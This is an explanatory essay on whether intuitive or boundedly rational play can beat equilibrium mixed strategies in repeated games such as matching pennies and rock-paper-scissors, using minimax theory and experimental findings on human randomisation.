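# Can boundedly rational or intuitive play beat equilibrium mixed strategies in repeated competitive games?

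## Mixed equilibrium, bounded rationality and what it means to outperform

In a repeated competitive game, such as matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors, the same players meet many times and each tries to anticipate the other. Game theorists' well-known solution is to choose at random, in fixed proportions, so that an opponent cannot predict the next move. Real players seldom manage this and instead follow habits, rules of thumb and hunches, but some of them still win. Whether such play can earn more than the game theorists' solution depends on the game, the opponent and what counts as earning more.

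The problem is older than game theory. In Edgar Allan Poe's *The Purloined Letter* (1844, reprinted in the 1978 edition of his tales), the detective Dupin describes a schoolboy of about eight who won all the marbles in his school at "even and odd". One player hides some marbles in a closed hand, and the other guesses whether the number is even or odd, winning a marble if right and losing one if wrong. Against what Dupin calls "an arrant simpleton", the boy guesses odd and loses because the number is even. He reckons that this opponent has only enough cunning to switch, so he guesses odd again and wins. After the same first round against a slightly cleverer opponent, he reckons that the opponent will think of switching, reject it as too obvious and stay with even, so he guesses even and wins.

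If the boy reads the closed hand correctly with probability q, he gains q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 marbles per round on average. Guessing by coin toss is right half the time whatever the opponent does, so it averages zero. Reading the opponent therefore beats the coin if q is above one half and does worse if q is below it. If the opponent also chooses by coin toss, q is one half however well the boy reads people, so he averages zero too.

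A small edge in each round becomes a larger one over a long match. *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle* (Eliaz and Rubinstein, 2011), in which laboratory guessers won 52.6 per cent of rounds, considers a match that ends when one player is k points ahead. If the guesser wins each round independently with probability q, he wins the match with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^k). At q = 0.526, this is about 0.6 for a lead of four points, 0.7 for eight and 0.89 for twenty. Poe's schoolboy could therefore plausibly win all his schoolmates' marbles with only a slight advantage, if they kept playing long enough.

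### Two games and their equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number measuring what the player gets in marbles, money or points. The single round that players repeat is called the stage game.

Poe's stage game is matching pennies with marbles in place of coins. In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. The Matcher wins if the coins match, and the Mismatcher wins if they differ. Poe's guesser is the Matcher. In the table, the Matcher chooses the row, and the Matcher's payoff is listed first in each cell.

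| Matcher ↓ / Mismatcher → | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game. More generally, a game is constant-sum if the payoffs always add up to the same total, which means one player can gain only what the other loses.

A mixed strategy is a rule that picks each action with a fixed probability, independently of past rounds. A best response is an action or strategy that earns the most against the opponent's actual play. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

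Matching pennies has exactly one Nash equilibrium. If the Mismatcher shows heads with probability p, the Matcher earns 2p − 1 on average from heads and 1 − 2p from tails. When p is above one half, the Matcher's only best response is to play heads every time. But the Mismatcher's best response to that is to play tails every time, which makes p zero and contradicts the assumption. The same argument, with heads and tails exchanged, rules out any p below one half. So p must be one half, and similar reasoning shows that the Matcher must also play heads with probability one half. Each player then earns zero on average from either action, and the only reason to mix them equally is that the opponent could exploit any other mixture.

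This indifference has an odd consequence when the payoffs are uneven. If the Matcher's prize for matching on heads rises from 1 to 7 and no other payoff changes, the Matcher still shows heads half the time in equilibrium, though one might expect it to be more often. Those proportions keep the Mismatcher indifferent, because the Mismatcher's payoffs have not changed. The Mismatcher adjusts instead, showing heads only one time in five. (Heads then earns the Matcher 7 × 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.6, and tails earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.) Each player's equilibrium proportions depend on the other player's payoffs, which is one reason people rarely find them by intuition.

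Rock-paper-scissors adds a third action. *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* (Zhou, 2016) describes a version in which the winner receives a payoff of *a*, which can be any number above 1, and the loser receives 0. If they tie, each player receives 1.

| Player X ↓ / Player Y → | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1, 1 | 0, a | a, 0 |
| Paper | a, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, a |
| Scissors | 0, a | a, 0 | 1, 1 |

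When a = 2, the two players' payoffs always total 2, so the game is constant-sum. This is ordinary rock-paper-scissors with one point added to every score of +1, 0 or −1. For any other a, the total depends on whether the round ends in a tie.

Here too there is only one equilibrium, in which each player chooses each action a third of the time. If Y never plays rock, scissors earns X more than paper does, so X drops paper. Rock then earns Y more than scissors does, so Y drops scissors and plays only paper. X responds by always playing scissors, but then Y should play rock, which contradicts the assumption that Y never does. The game is symmetric across the three actions, so neither player can leave out any of them.

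A player who uses all three actions must be indifferent among them. If Y plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, X is indifferent only if r + as = p + ar = s + ap. Rearranging these equations shows that each probability is a weighted average of the other two. The largest can be an average of the others only if all three are equal, so each probability is 1/3 and every action earns X an average of (1 + a)/3.

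### What repetition adds

In a single round, players can base their choices only on the payoffs, but in a repeated game they can also use the history of play. A strategy can then be any rule that assigns a choice to every possible history. Ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors can produce about 3.5 billion different histories.

Histories let players learn. Poe's boy lost his first marble to the simpleton, but he learned from the loss what the simpleton had just done. Histories also let players build reputations, which are what their opponents have come to expect of them. A player may repeat an action for a few rounds, accepting some losses, so that the opponent starts to count on it, and then break the pattern.

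As Eliaz and Rubinstein note, Shachat and Wooders showed in 2001 that when games like matching pennies are repeated, the equilibrium is to play the stage-game equilibrium in every round, even for players who dislike or enjoy risk. For players who care only about their average winnings, this is because a scheme based on past rounds can give one player more than the equilibrium payoff only by giving the other less, and the other can always go back to tossing a coin. "Equilibrium play" therefore means playing one's part of the stage game's mixed equilibrium in every round, whatever has happened so far. If the game is not constant-sum, promises and threats can benefit both players, and a long repeated game may have other equilibria.

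### Bounded rationality and intuition

People depart from equilibrium play for at least two reasons, which are easy to confuse. One is that they have limited information and ability to calculate. Herbert Simon, the economist and political scientist who introduced the idea of bounded rationality, proposed in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) to replace the all-calculating "economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity of real organisms. He thought human reasoning could at best crudely approximate the rationality assumed in game-theoretical models.

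Simon's favourite illustration was chess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he estimated that an exact game-theoretic solution would require a player to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. He also estimated roughly, for two middle-game positions, that sixteen moves allowed about 10^24 legal variations, but that a player who searched only for clearly winning positions needed to consider fewer than a hundred. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon granted that game theory had clarified situations in which people try to outguess each other. He denied that, for most of these situations, it had produced advice that anyone with limited computing power could use.

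That complaint fits chess better than matching pennies, where the equilibrium is easy to work out. People have trouble playing it because, without a coin, they have to produce a random sequence unaided. Bounded rationality therefore covers limits on time, memory and the ability to randomise as well as on computation, and which limits matter depends on the game.

The other departure is intuition, a fast judgement whose grounds the player cannot state. It differs from bounded rationality because an intuitive player may have ample computing power, and a bounded player may reason explicitly with a simple rule. Simon allowed for this difference when he conceded that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious mind, though he saw no evidence that people perform the calculations that classical theory requires.

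In Dupin's version, Poe's boy reasons step by step about what his opponent will think, which economists now call level-k thinking. A level-0 player follows some naive habit, a level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. Eliaz and Rubinstein place the two simpletons at levels 0 and 1 and the boy at level 2. They also have the simpler opponent repeat his action after a success, whereas in Poe's text he switches. This small discrepancy exposes a weakness in level-k reasoning, because a naive player might as easily stay as switch. If the boy assumes the wrong habit, he will guess wrong every time, even if the rest of his reasoning is correct.

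The boy gives a different explanation. He arranges his face to match his opponent's and waits to see what thoughts or feelings arise. This is intuition in the ordinary sense, and whether it deserves trust depends on the opponent. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, conclude that intuitive judgements should be assessed by how predictable the environment is and how much chance the person has had to learn its regularities, because confidence is a poor guide. A schoolmate with habits meets the first condition, but one who chooses by tossing a coin does not, however well the boy reads faces.

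### Three meanings of "outperform"

A claim that some rule or hunch "beats equilibrium" can mean that a player earns more than the value of the game, that a player earns more than an equilibrium player would have earned against the same opponents, or that the players together earn more than they would in equilibrium. All three concern average payoffs, so a single match is weak evidence for any of them. Two players who choose by tossing coins in 24 rounds of matching pennies finish level only about 16 per cent of the time, and otherwise one of them finishes ahead by chance.

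The concept of value applies to two-player constant-sum games. For zero-sum games, Karlin and Peres (2015) define it in *Game Theory, Alive* as the expected gain that one player can guarantee and the expected loss that the other can guarantee not to exceed, even if each knows the other's strategy. The value is zero in matching pennies and one point per round in rock-paper-scissors with a = 2. A player can earn more than the value only by exploiting an opponent who has departed from equilibrium. For instance, against a Mismatcher who shows heads 60 per cent of the time, a Matcher who always plays heads earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round. The two players cannot both earn more than their equilibrium payoffs, since whatever one gains the other loses.

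In those two games, a player who earns more than the value also earns more than an equilibrium player would against the same opponent, because an equilibrium player earns exactly the value against everybody. The two standards can differ in games that contain bad actions. Suppose rock-paper-scissors, scored +1, 0 and −1, has a fourth action, feather, which loses to the other three and ties with itself. In equilibrium nobody plays feather, and the value is still zero. If an opponent plays feather half the time and spreads the remaining rounds evenly over the other actions, an equilibrium player earns 0.5 per round without trying to exploit the opponent. A player who also plays feather one round in ten, and otherwise mixes evenly over the other three actions, earns 0.4, which is well above the value but less than equilibrium play would have earned. In any two-player constant-sum game, a player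 who earns more than equilibrium play would have earned must also earn more than the value, because equilibrium play never earns less than the value.

Comparing a player with an equilibrium player is harder if the opponents learn, because they would have seen a different history against the equilibrium player and might have played differently. This doesn't matter in matching pennies, where the equilibrium player averages zero whatever the opponent does. Outside constant-sum games, an equilibrium player's average payoff may depend on the opponent's play. In the version of matching pennies with a prize of 7, the equilibrium payoff is 0.6, but a Matcher who mixes half and half averages 3 against an opponent who always shows heads and 0 against one who always shows tails.

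In a constant-sum game, the players together cannot earn more than in equilibrium, since their total is the same however they play. In Zhou's rock-paper-scissors they can, unless the prize for winning, a, is 2. If a is 5, equilibrium gives each player an average of 2 points per round, whereas two players who avoid ties and share the wins equally average 2.5 each. If a is 1.5, the players do better by tying. Equilibrium then gives each about 0.83, while two players who always choose the same action get 1 each. Neither result is stable within a single round, because a player could gain by switching to the action that beats the other's. Both results also require that neither player use the equilibrium strategy, because against someone who mixes all three actions evenly, a third of rounds end in ties on average, whatever the other player does.

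## What equilibrium play guarantees and what it forgoes

In a constant-sum game, equilibrium play averages at least the value of the game against any opponent. In many of these games, it also averages no more than that, even when the opponent plays badly.

Pursue-Evade, a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes, is simple enough to show in numbers both what equilibrium play guarantees and what it forgoes. Two players, Row and Column, each choose Left or Right. Column gives Row 1 point if both choose Left, 2 points if both choose Right, and nothing if they differ.

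| Row ↓ / Column → | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

### The minimax theorem

If Row had to announce an action before Column chose, Column would pick the other action and Row would get 0. If Column had to announce first, Column would announce Left, because Row would earn less by matching Left than by matching Right. Row would then match Left and get 1 point. Going first is therefore a disadvantage, and its size is the 1-point difference between Row's two payoffs.

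The handicap disappears if the players announce probabilities but keep the result of the random draw secret. If Row announces Left with probability r, Row averages r when Column plays Left and 2(1 − r) when Column plays Right. Column will choose whichever is smaller, so Row does best by making them equal at r = 2/3, which gives Row an average of 2/3. If Column announces Left with probability c, Row can average c by playing Left or 2(1 − c) by playing Right, and will choose the larger. Column minimizes that amount by setting c = 2/3, and Row again averages 2/3.

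John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the same thing happens in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of actions. If u(p, q) is Row's average payoff when Row uses the mixed strategy p and Column uses q, then

max over p of min over q of u(p, q) = min over q of max over p of u(p, q) = v.

This is the minimax theorem. The left expression is the highest average that Row can guarantee. A strategy that guarantees it is a maximin strategy, and much of the literature calls using one "minimax play". The middle expression is the lowest average Column can hold Row to. Both equal v, the value of the game, which is 2/3 in Pursue-Evade. The theorem extends to constant-sum games, because adding a fixed amount to a player's payoffs doesn't change which strategies are best.

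Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Minimax principle* gives an equivalent statement. If p* and q* are maximin strategies for Row and Column, then for every p and q

u(p, q*) ≤ u(p*, q*) ≤ u(p*, q).

The left inequality shows that Row cannot gain by abandoning p*, and the right one shows that Column cannot gain by abandoning q*, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Since u(p*, q*) is v, the right inequality also implies that p* guarantees Row at least v, whatever Column does.

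The guarantee also holds in repeated play. Column may study the whole history of play and may even know Row's probabilities, but Row's next draw is independent of the past, so Row's expected payoff in the next round is still at least v. As UMBC's *Mixed Strategies and Strictly vs. Non-Strictly Determined Zero-Sum Games* notes, the guarantee covers the average over Row's random draws, not the result of any particular set of draws. If both players use their equilibrium strategies for 200 rounds of Pursue-Evade, Row's expected total is 133 points with a standard deviation of about 9. Column can lower the standard deviation to about 7 by always playing Left or raise it to about 13 by always playing Right, but cannot change the expected total.

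The theorem also implies that Column cannot change Row's expected payoff by switching among the actions in Column's equilibrium mix. When Row plays p*, each of these actions earns Row at least v, and their average, weighted by Column's equilibrium probabilities, is exactly v. If any of them earned Row more than v, another would have to earn less, which the guarantee rules out. So each earns Row exactly v, and so does any mixture of them. In Pursue-Evade, Column's equilibrium mix includes both actions. Row's equilibrium strategy matches Left two-thirds of the time for 1 point and Right one-third of the time for 2 points, so Row's expected payoff is 2/3 against either action.

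### What an exploiter gains and risks

Now suppose Column plays Left only 51 per cent of the time. Left earns Row 0.51 points on average and Right earns 2 × 0.49 = 0.98, so Row's best response is to play Right every time. Equilibrium play still earns 0.67, so it forgoes 0.31 per round, or about 63 points over 200 rounds.

But Column can easily notice if Row always plays Right. If Column then switches to always playing Left, Row earns nothing. Row can compromise by going halfway and playing Left one-third of the time.

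| Row's strategy | Column plays Left 51% of the time | Column always plays Left | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (Left 2/3 of the time) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Halfway (Left 1/3 of the time) | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always Right | 0.98 | 0 | 0.67 |

The table's last column gives each strategy's exploitability, which is how far a best-responding opponent can push its payoff below the value of the game. At 51 per cent, the player Column has an exploitability of 0.31, which is the amount Row can gain.

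Compared with always playing Right, the halfway strategy halves both the possible gain and the possible loss, so Row still stands to gain 0.47 points for every point at risk. If Column has to be in one of the two states in the table, either departure from equilibrium raises Row's expected score only if the chance that Column is still playing Left 51 per cent of the time is above 68 per cent.

In a long match, the result depends on how quickly each player notices what the other is doing. Row gains about 6.3 points over equilibrium play by always playing Right for twenty rounds against the 51 per cent opponent. If Column then switches to Left and Row takes ten rounds to notice, Row loses 6.7 points.

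### Why small errors are cheap and hard to see

Row's average payoff in Pursue-Evade can be written as

2/3 + 3 × (r − 2/3) × (c − 2/3),

where r and c are again the probabilities with which Row and Column play Left. The second term multiplies one player's departure from equilibrium by the other's. If either player is exactly at equilibrium, it is zero and the other player's error costs nothing. If both are close, it is tiny. When both play Left 60 per cent of the time, Row averages 0.68 instead of 0.667, a difference of less than 3 points over 200 rounds. Luck alone will usually move the total by more than that.

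A player who responded perfectly to an opponent playing Left 60 per cent of the time, instead of the equilibrium two-thirds, would gain more, about 0.13 per round, but would first have to notice the error. The test used in *Man versus Nash* (Shachat, Swarthout and Wei, 2011) rejects a two-thirds mix over 100 rounds only if there are fewer than 58 Lefts or more than 76. An opponent whose true rate is 60 per cent would pass about seven times in ten. *Do We Detect and Exploit Mixed Strategy Play by Opponents?* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2003) also describes payoffs as relatively flat near equilibrium, and its subjects reliably profited only from opponents more than about fifteen percentage points away from it.

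A player who roughly approximates the equilibrium and one who plays it exactly will earn nearly the same against most human opponents, so earning about as much as an exact equilibrium player is poor evidence that someone has mastered equilibrium play.

### Errors that equilibrium play does punish

The equilibrium player's average is guaranteed to equal the value of the game only when the opponent sticks to actions in their equilibrium mix. If the opponent plays an action outside that mix, such as the feather in the earlier version of rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player can average more.

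Even then, equilibrium play can earn less than another strategy would. Suppose Column in Pursue-Evade has a third action, Pay, which gives Row 1 point whatever Row does. Column never uses it in equilibrium, because mixing Left and Right loses only 2/3 of a point per round on average. If Column still plays Pay in 30 per cent of rounds and Left in the rest, Row's equilibrium strategy averages 0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.77 points per round, but Row could earn 1 point every round by always playing Left.

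How much equilibrium play forgoes therefore depends on how many mistakes the game allows that an equilibrium player profits from. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors allow none. Two-player poker allows many, so an equilibrium player can beat weak opponents there without studying them.

### Games in which the equilibrium strategy guarantees less

Outside constant-sum games, an opponent who pursues their own payoff is not necessarily trying to reduce yours. Equilibrium strategies can then differ from maximin strategies, which maximize a player's guaranteed expected payoff. In the game Gamble-Safe, for example, Safe always earns a player 1 point. Gamble earns Row 2 points if Column also plays Gamble, and it earns Column 2 points if Row plays Safe. Otherwise, Gamble earns 0.

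| Row ↓ / Column → | Gamble | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Safe | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, both players gamble half the time and average 1 point each, the same amount that Safe guarantees. The equilibrium strategy guarantees less, because Row averages only 0.5 points when Row mixes half and half and Column plays Safe.

John Harsanyi called games like this unprofitable, meaning that a player's maximin strategy guarantees the equilibrium payoff but the equilibrium strategy does not. *The unprofitability of mixed-strategy equilibria in two-person games* (Holler, 1990) studied when this happens with two actions per player. In a fully mixed equilibrium, Column's mix gives Row the same average payoff, e, whatever Row does. Suppose Row also has a strategy, like Safe here, that yields the same average payoff, g, whatever Column does. When Row plays that strategy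 against Column's equilibrium mix, Row's average must be both e and g, so the guaranteed payoff equals the equilibrium payoff.

Harsanyi concluded that players of such games should use their maximin strategies. *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) reports that Aumann and Maschler, in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972), were unsure what to recommend but preferred maximin. By 1985 Aumann was firmer, writing that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies."

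The first of two difficulties with this advice is that it stops being good advice for both players once they expect each other to follow it. If Column is sure that Row will play Safe, Column should gamble and get 2. Row should then gamble too, which makes Column prefer Safe again, and so on. If Row stays with Safe anyway, Row still gets 1, because Column's extra point doesn't reduce Row's payoff. So two maximin players are not in equilibrium, but it doesn't follow that being exploited would hurt Row.

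The other difficulty is that the guarantee can depend on actions nobody has reason to take. Ismail starts with a game equivalent to Aumann and Maschler's, in which maximin play guarantees the two players their equilibrium payoffs of 3 and 4. Ismail then gives both players an extra action, "trick", which gives its user 0 and leaves an opponent who plays anything else with slightly less than 0. The old equilibrium remains, since neither player would give up 3 or 4 points to play an action worth 0. But no ordinary action now guarantees even 0, so the maximin strategy is to play trick and get 0 to guard against a threat that no sensible opponent would carry out.

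Maximin play can also do strictly better than equilibrium play. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests...?*, construct a game with three actions per player in which two maximin players average 6.125 each and two equilibrium players average 5.75. When a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player gets 5.75 and the equilibrium player 5.625. If each player has only two actions, maximin play by both cannot beat every equilibrium for both players. Once one player has three actions, it can, and not just in isolated cases, though such games are not the norm. Across all symmetric three-action games with ranked payoffs, the same comparison favoured neither approach on balance.

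Having several equilibria creates another problem, because the players may aim for different ones. In another of Hargreaves Heap and Seven's examples, one equilibrium gives the players 4 and 2, and the other gives them 3 and 5. If each player is equally likely to aim for either, they aim for different equilibria half the time and get nothing, so each averages only 1.75. Maximin play would have guaranteed each of them 2 without either needing to know the other's payoffs.

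### What people do in unprofitable games

Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, found that players often abandoned the equilibrium strategy, as Harsanyi's case for maximin implies they should, but did not consistently play the safe maximin strategy instead. The two games they used gave each player three actions and differed in how risky the equilibrium strategy was. Neither equilibrium nor maximin play accounted for more than 53 per cent of choices in either game.

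People's difficulty in producing random sequences is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, an experiment with two actions per player, subjects chose the probabilities directly, and their choices were still far from both solutions. Quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players make mistakes but are less likely to make those that lower their payoff more, predicted the average choices well. Such a model suits games in which many errors barely reduce a player's payoff.

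When two people play each other, it is hard to tell whether they have rejected the equilibrium or are still adjusting to each other. Shachat and colleagues removed that ambiguity by having a computer play its part of the equilibrium. They recruited 60 undergraduates, assigned half to Pursue-Evade and half to Gamble-Safe, and had each play 200 rounds for tokens worth ten cents. The students played each other for the first 23 rounds, and from round 24 they all played the computer. The experimenters concealed the change to see how people behave when they think they face another person.

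Against this opponent, every strategy earned the students the equilibrium payoff on average. The experiment therefore cannot show whether their habits were better than equilibrium play. It tests whether facing an equilibrium opponent leads people to play closer to equilibrium when they have no financial reason to change.

In the last 100 rounds of Gamble-Safe, 21 of the 30 students gambled at a rate that differed significantly from one half. Caution explains some of this, since 16 of them gambled significantly less than half the time, but only one student played Safe in every round. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) found that adding risk aversion to a quantal response model explained similar departures in other games. Risk aversion fits the Column players here, ten of whom leaned towards Safe and none towards Gamble. It fits the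 Row players less well, because five of the fifteen gambled significantly more than half the time, although they faced the same even bet between 0 and 2.

Shachat and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which players switch among a few fixed strategies. It implied that Row players in Gamble-Safe would eventually spend 90 per cent of their time on the equilibrium mix. That estimate is doubtful because 11 of the 15 Row players failed a simpler test of whether they played that mix. Even a student who fits it may only be dividing choices equally, because the equilibrium mix in this game is an even split.

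In Pursue-Evade, equal proportions differ from equilibrium proportions, and the even split was more common. In the same model, Column players used equal proportions 54 per cent of the time in the long run and equilibrium proportions only 10 per cent. In the last 100 rounds, 14 of the 15 Column players and 6 of the 15 Row players played Left at rates significantly different from the equilibrium rate of two-thirds.

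Two of those Column players had almost stopped mixing. In 100 rounds, one chose Left once and the other three times. An opponent who noticed could have played Right every time and taken nearly 2 points per round from them. The computer, playing its equilibrium strategy, could expect only two-thirds of a point per round.

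## How people fail to play randomly

A player who almost always picks the same action, as those two Column players did, is using the wrong proportions. But players who get the proportions right can be just as easy to beat. Someone who alternates heads and tails in matching pennies shows each side half the time, yet an opponent who spots the pattern will win every round. Equilibrium play therefore requires choosing each action in the right proportion and making each choice independently of everything that has happened before.

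The second test is harder to apply because a choice can depend on the past in endless ways. Researchers often count runs, unbroken stretches of the same action. A hundred tosses of a fair coin produce about 50 runs on average, while strict alternation produces 100, so counting runs reveals the alternation. But repeating heads, heads, tails, tails also produces 50 runs and is just as predictable. A sequence with no pattern of its own can still fail the test if it depends on the opponent's earlier choices. A player who always copies the opponent's last choice will look perfectly random against an opponent who tosses a coin, but will lose every round to one who notices the copying. Economists call any such link with earlier choices or outcomes serial dependence.

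### One card game, two conclusions

In 1987 Barry O'Neill published an experiment in which 25 pairs of people played a card game 105 times. Each player held an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and showed one card per round. The first player won if both showed jokers or two different number cards. Otherwise the second player won. The winner got a nickel and the loser got nothing. Because each round had only two possible results, attitudes to risk made no difference.

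If the second player shows the joker with probability j and the three number cards equally often, the first player wins with probability j by showing the joker and 2(1 − j)/3 by showing a number card. The two probabilities are equal when j is 0.4. In equilibrium both players show the joker 40 per cent of the time and each number card 20 per cent, and the first player wins 40 per cent of rounds.

O'Neill's players came close to this on average. The study-group slides *Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium (MSE)* report that the first players chose the joker 36 per cent of the time and the second players 43 per cent, and that both chose each number card between 17 and 23 per cent of the time. O'Neill took the results as support for the theory.

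Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed. They found strong serial dependence and no sign that players moved closer to equilibrium play with experience. According to the slides' summary of their analysis, 48 per cent of players let their own earlier choices affect whether they showed the joker, 30 per cent reacted to the opponent's earlier choices, and 62 per cent showed some kind of dependence. Players usually erred by switching too often. A test that counts runs of jokers and of other cards identified 15 of the 50 players as non-random, compared with the two or three expected by chance, and 13 of the 15 had too many runs. Professional tennis players also switch too often when they serve, but to a lesser degree.

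O'Neill's averages and Brown and Rosenthal's correlations can both be right, because averaging hides the order of choices and the differences between people. If one player shows the joker 20 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, their average matches the equilibrium's 40 per cent, but both are exploitable. An opponent faces one person's sequence, not the average of 25, so Brown and Rosenthal's analysis is the better guide to whether anyone was playing the equilibrium. They also inferred that the players did not believe their opponents were playing it, because the players reacted to their opponents' past choices, which would not help them predict the next choice of someone playing the equilibrium. That inference is less secure, because people may react out of habit.

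Okano (2008), in *Minimax Play by Teams*, had 36 individuals and 36 two-person teams play O'Neill's game on computers. Only 3 teams used proportions significantly different from equilibrium, about as many as chance would produce, compared with 8 individuals. But 5 teams and 3 individuals failed the runs test, and taken together the teams' choices were clearly not independent from round to round. Talking to a partner seems to have helped people get the proportions right but not randomize the order.

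O'Neill's players switched too often, but Okano's tended to err in the other direction. At a looser threshold, 12 teams and individuals failed the runs test, and 11 of them switched too rarely. One explanation, which Okano takes from earlier researchers, is that flipping cards face to face encourages people to alternate, while clicking anonymously on a screen encourages them to repeat. If so, an opponent can't safely assume that people switch too much.

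### Competition makes people more random

Psychologists had long known that people asked to write down a random sequence balance the totals too carefully and avoid long runs. Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu suspected that asking for randomness was part of the problem, and in the 1990s they compared such sequences with play in a competitive game. Some people played matching pennies 150 times, round by round. Others wrote down all 150 of their plays in advance, and a third group wrote down the results of 150 imaginary coin tosses. According to the slides, a statistical test rejected randomness for 40 per cent of people who played round by round, 65 per cent of those who wrote their plays in advance and 80 per cent of those who imagined coin tosses.

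Wanting to win cannot fully explain the improvement, because people who planned their plays in advance were in the same game as those who chose round by round. Seeing the opponent's choices may break up the habits people fall into when producing a sequence alone. Still, two in five players remained detectably non-random.

Rapoport and Budescu attributed the remaining errors to limited memory. In their account, people remember only their last few choices and pick the next one to keep that short stretch balanced, so they alternate too much. The slides give estimated chances of another head of 0.42 after one head, 0.32 after two and 0.21 after three, compared with 0.5 each time for a fair coin. If a player chose that way, an opponent who guessed tails after three heads would win 79 per cent of the time.

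Other research has found that people can do better. *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity* (2021) measured how far a computer could compress people's sequences, since a patterned sequence takes less space to describe. In rock-paper-scissors against a computer, people could reach a level of randomness statistically indistinguishable from that of a computer's random-number generator. They did no better when told that the computer was using their past choices against them, so they had to be as random as possible, and they did not reach the same level outside the game. However, this measure cannot detect whether a player is copying the opponent, because it is based only on the player's own sequence.

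As in the unprofitable game where subjects chose their own probabilities, an inability to randomise does not fully explain departures from equilibrium. In another design, players divide 100 choices among their actions, and a computer shuffles the choices and plays the top one. According to the slides, departures from equilibrium are then small but still statistically significant, and about 10 per cent of players assign all 100 choices to one action.

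### Habits, labels and positions

The best-known habit in rock-paper-scissors is win-stay, lose-shift: repeating a move after a win and changing it after a loss. Wang, Xu and Zhou reported it in 2014 among players whose opponents kept changing. In *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues, 2016), 31 participants played 225 rounds against a computer that chose at random. After a win, they repeated their move slightly more often than chance, but the difference was not significant. After a loss or a draw, they changed their move significantly more often than chance.

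After a loss or a draw, people leaned towards the move that would have beaten their opponent's last move. Someone who loses with rock to paper then tends to play scissors, and someone who draws with rock tends to play paper. A winner who repeats is also playing the move that beats the opponent's last one. This is level-1 thinking, the best response to a naive opponent who repeats their last move. An opponent who expects this can exploit it by playing the move that their own last move beats.

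Participants in Dyson and colleagues' study chose rock 35.6 per cent of the time, close to the roughly 36 per cent found in two earlier studies, but the preference was not statistically significant in this small sample. They played for no money against a computer that never took advantage of them, so they had little reason to suppress their habits.

Labels and positions matter in other games too. O'Neill's second players chose the ace more often than the two or the three, although the three cards were equivalent. Okano replaced the cards with colours to avoid this. In Eliaz and Rubinstein's matching pennies experiment, guessers had a slight edge even though the two roles are equally strong.

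The effect is much larger in the hide-and-seek games that Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller studied in the 1990s. One person hides a prize in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A, and another person gets one guess. In equilibrium, both choose each box a quarter of the time. But hiders and seekers alike tend to avoid the ends and the box marked B. When Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri pooled results from games of this kind in 2007, 37 per cent of hiders and 46 per cent of seekers had chosen the third box. Hiders wanted an inconspicuous place, but seekers favoured the same box. These were not long matches against a single opponent, so the results show only how people play at first.

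### Mixed results and cancelling habits

Several experiments have found weak patterns or none. *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (2022) found that participants as a group did not tend to repeat a move after winning or change it after losing, even though they faced neither a human opponent nor a computer that tried to exploit them. The only general biases were slight preferences for particular moves.

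A group average can also look random because people's habits cancel out. In *Paper-Rock-Scissors*, Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez had 45 pairs play 100 rounds of the game. On average, players repeated their last move about a third of the time and switched to each of the other two about as often, whether they had just won, tied or lost. But tests of each player found that the choices of 36 of the 90 depended on the last result, when chance would produce four or five such players. Some of them followed win-stay, lose-shift and others did the reverse.

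Zhang and colleagues altered the payoffs so that equilibrium required paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. Players weren't shown the payoffs and had to learn them from experience. They chose rock 32 per cent of the time, paper 35 per cent and scissors 33 per cent. Against an opponent who chose each action equally often, always playing rock would earn 2.33 points per round, compared with 2 at equilibrium. However, the researchers excluded pairs in which either player chose the same action in more than half the rounds. A player following the equilibrium would have about a 46 per cent chance of exceeding that limit by choosing paper more than 50 times in 100 rounds.

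### What a pattern is worth

Suppose the winner of a round of rock-paper-scissors gains one stake, the loser loses one, and a tie pays nothing. If an opponent repeats their last move 40 per cent of the time and plays each of the others 30 per cent of the time, the best response is the move that beats their last one. It wins with probability 0.4 and loses with probability 0.3, so the opponent loses an average of 0.1 of a stake per round. The opponent still plays each move a third of the time in the long run, so a test of proportions would not reveal the pattern.

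| Opponent's habit | Best response | Average gain, in stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Plays rock 35.6% of the time and the others about equally | Paper | 0.03 per round |
| Repeats the last move 40% of the time, plays each other move 30% | The move that beats the opponent's last move | 0.1 per round |
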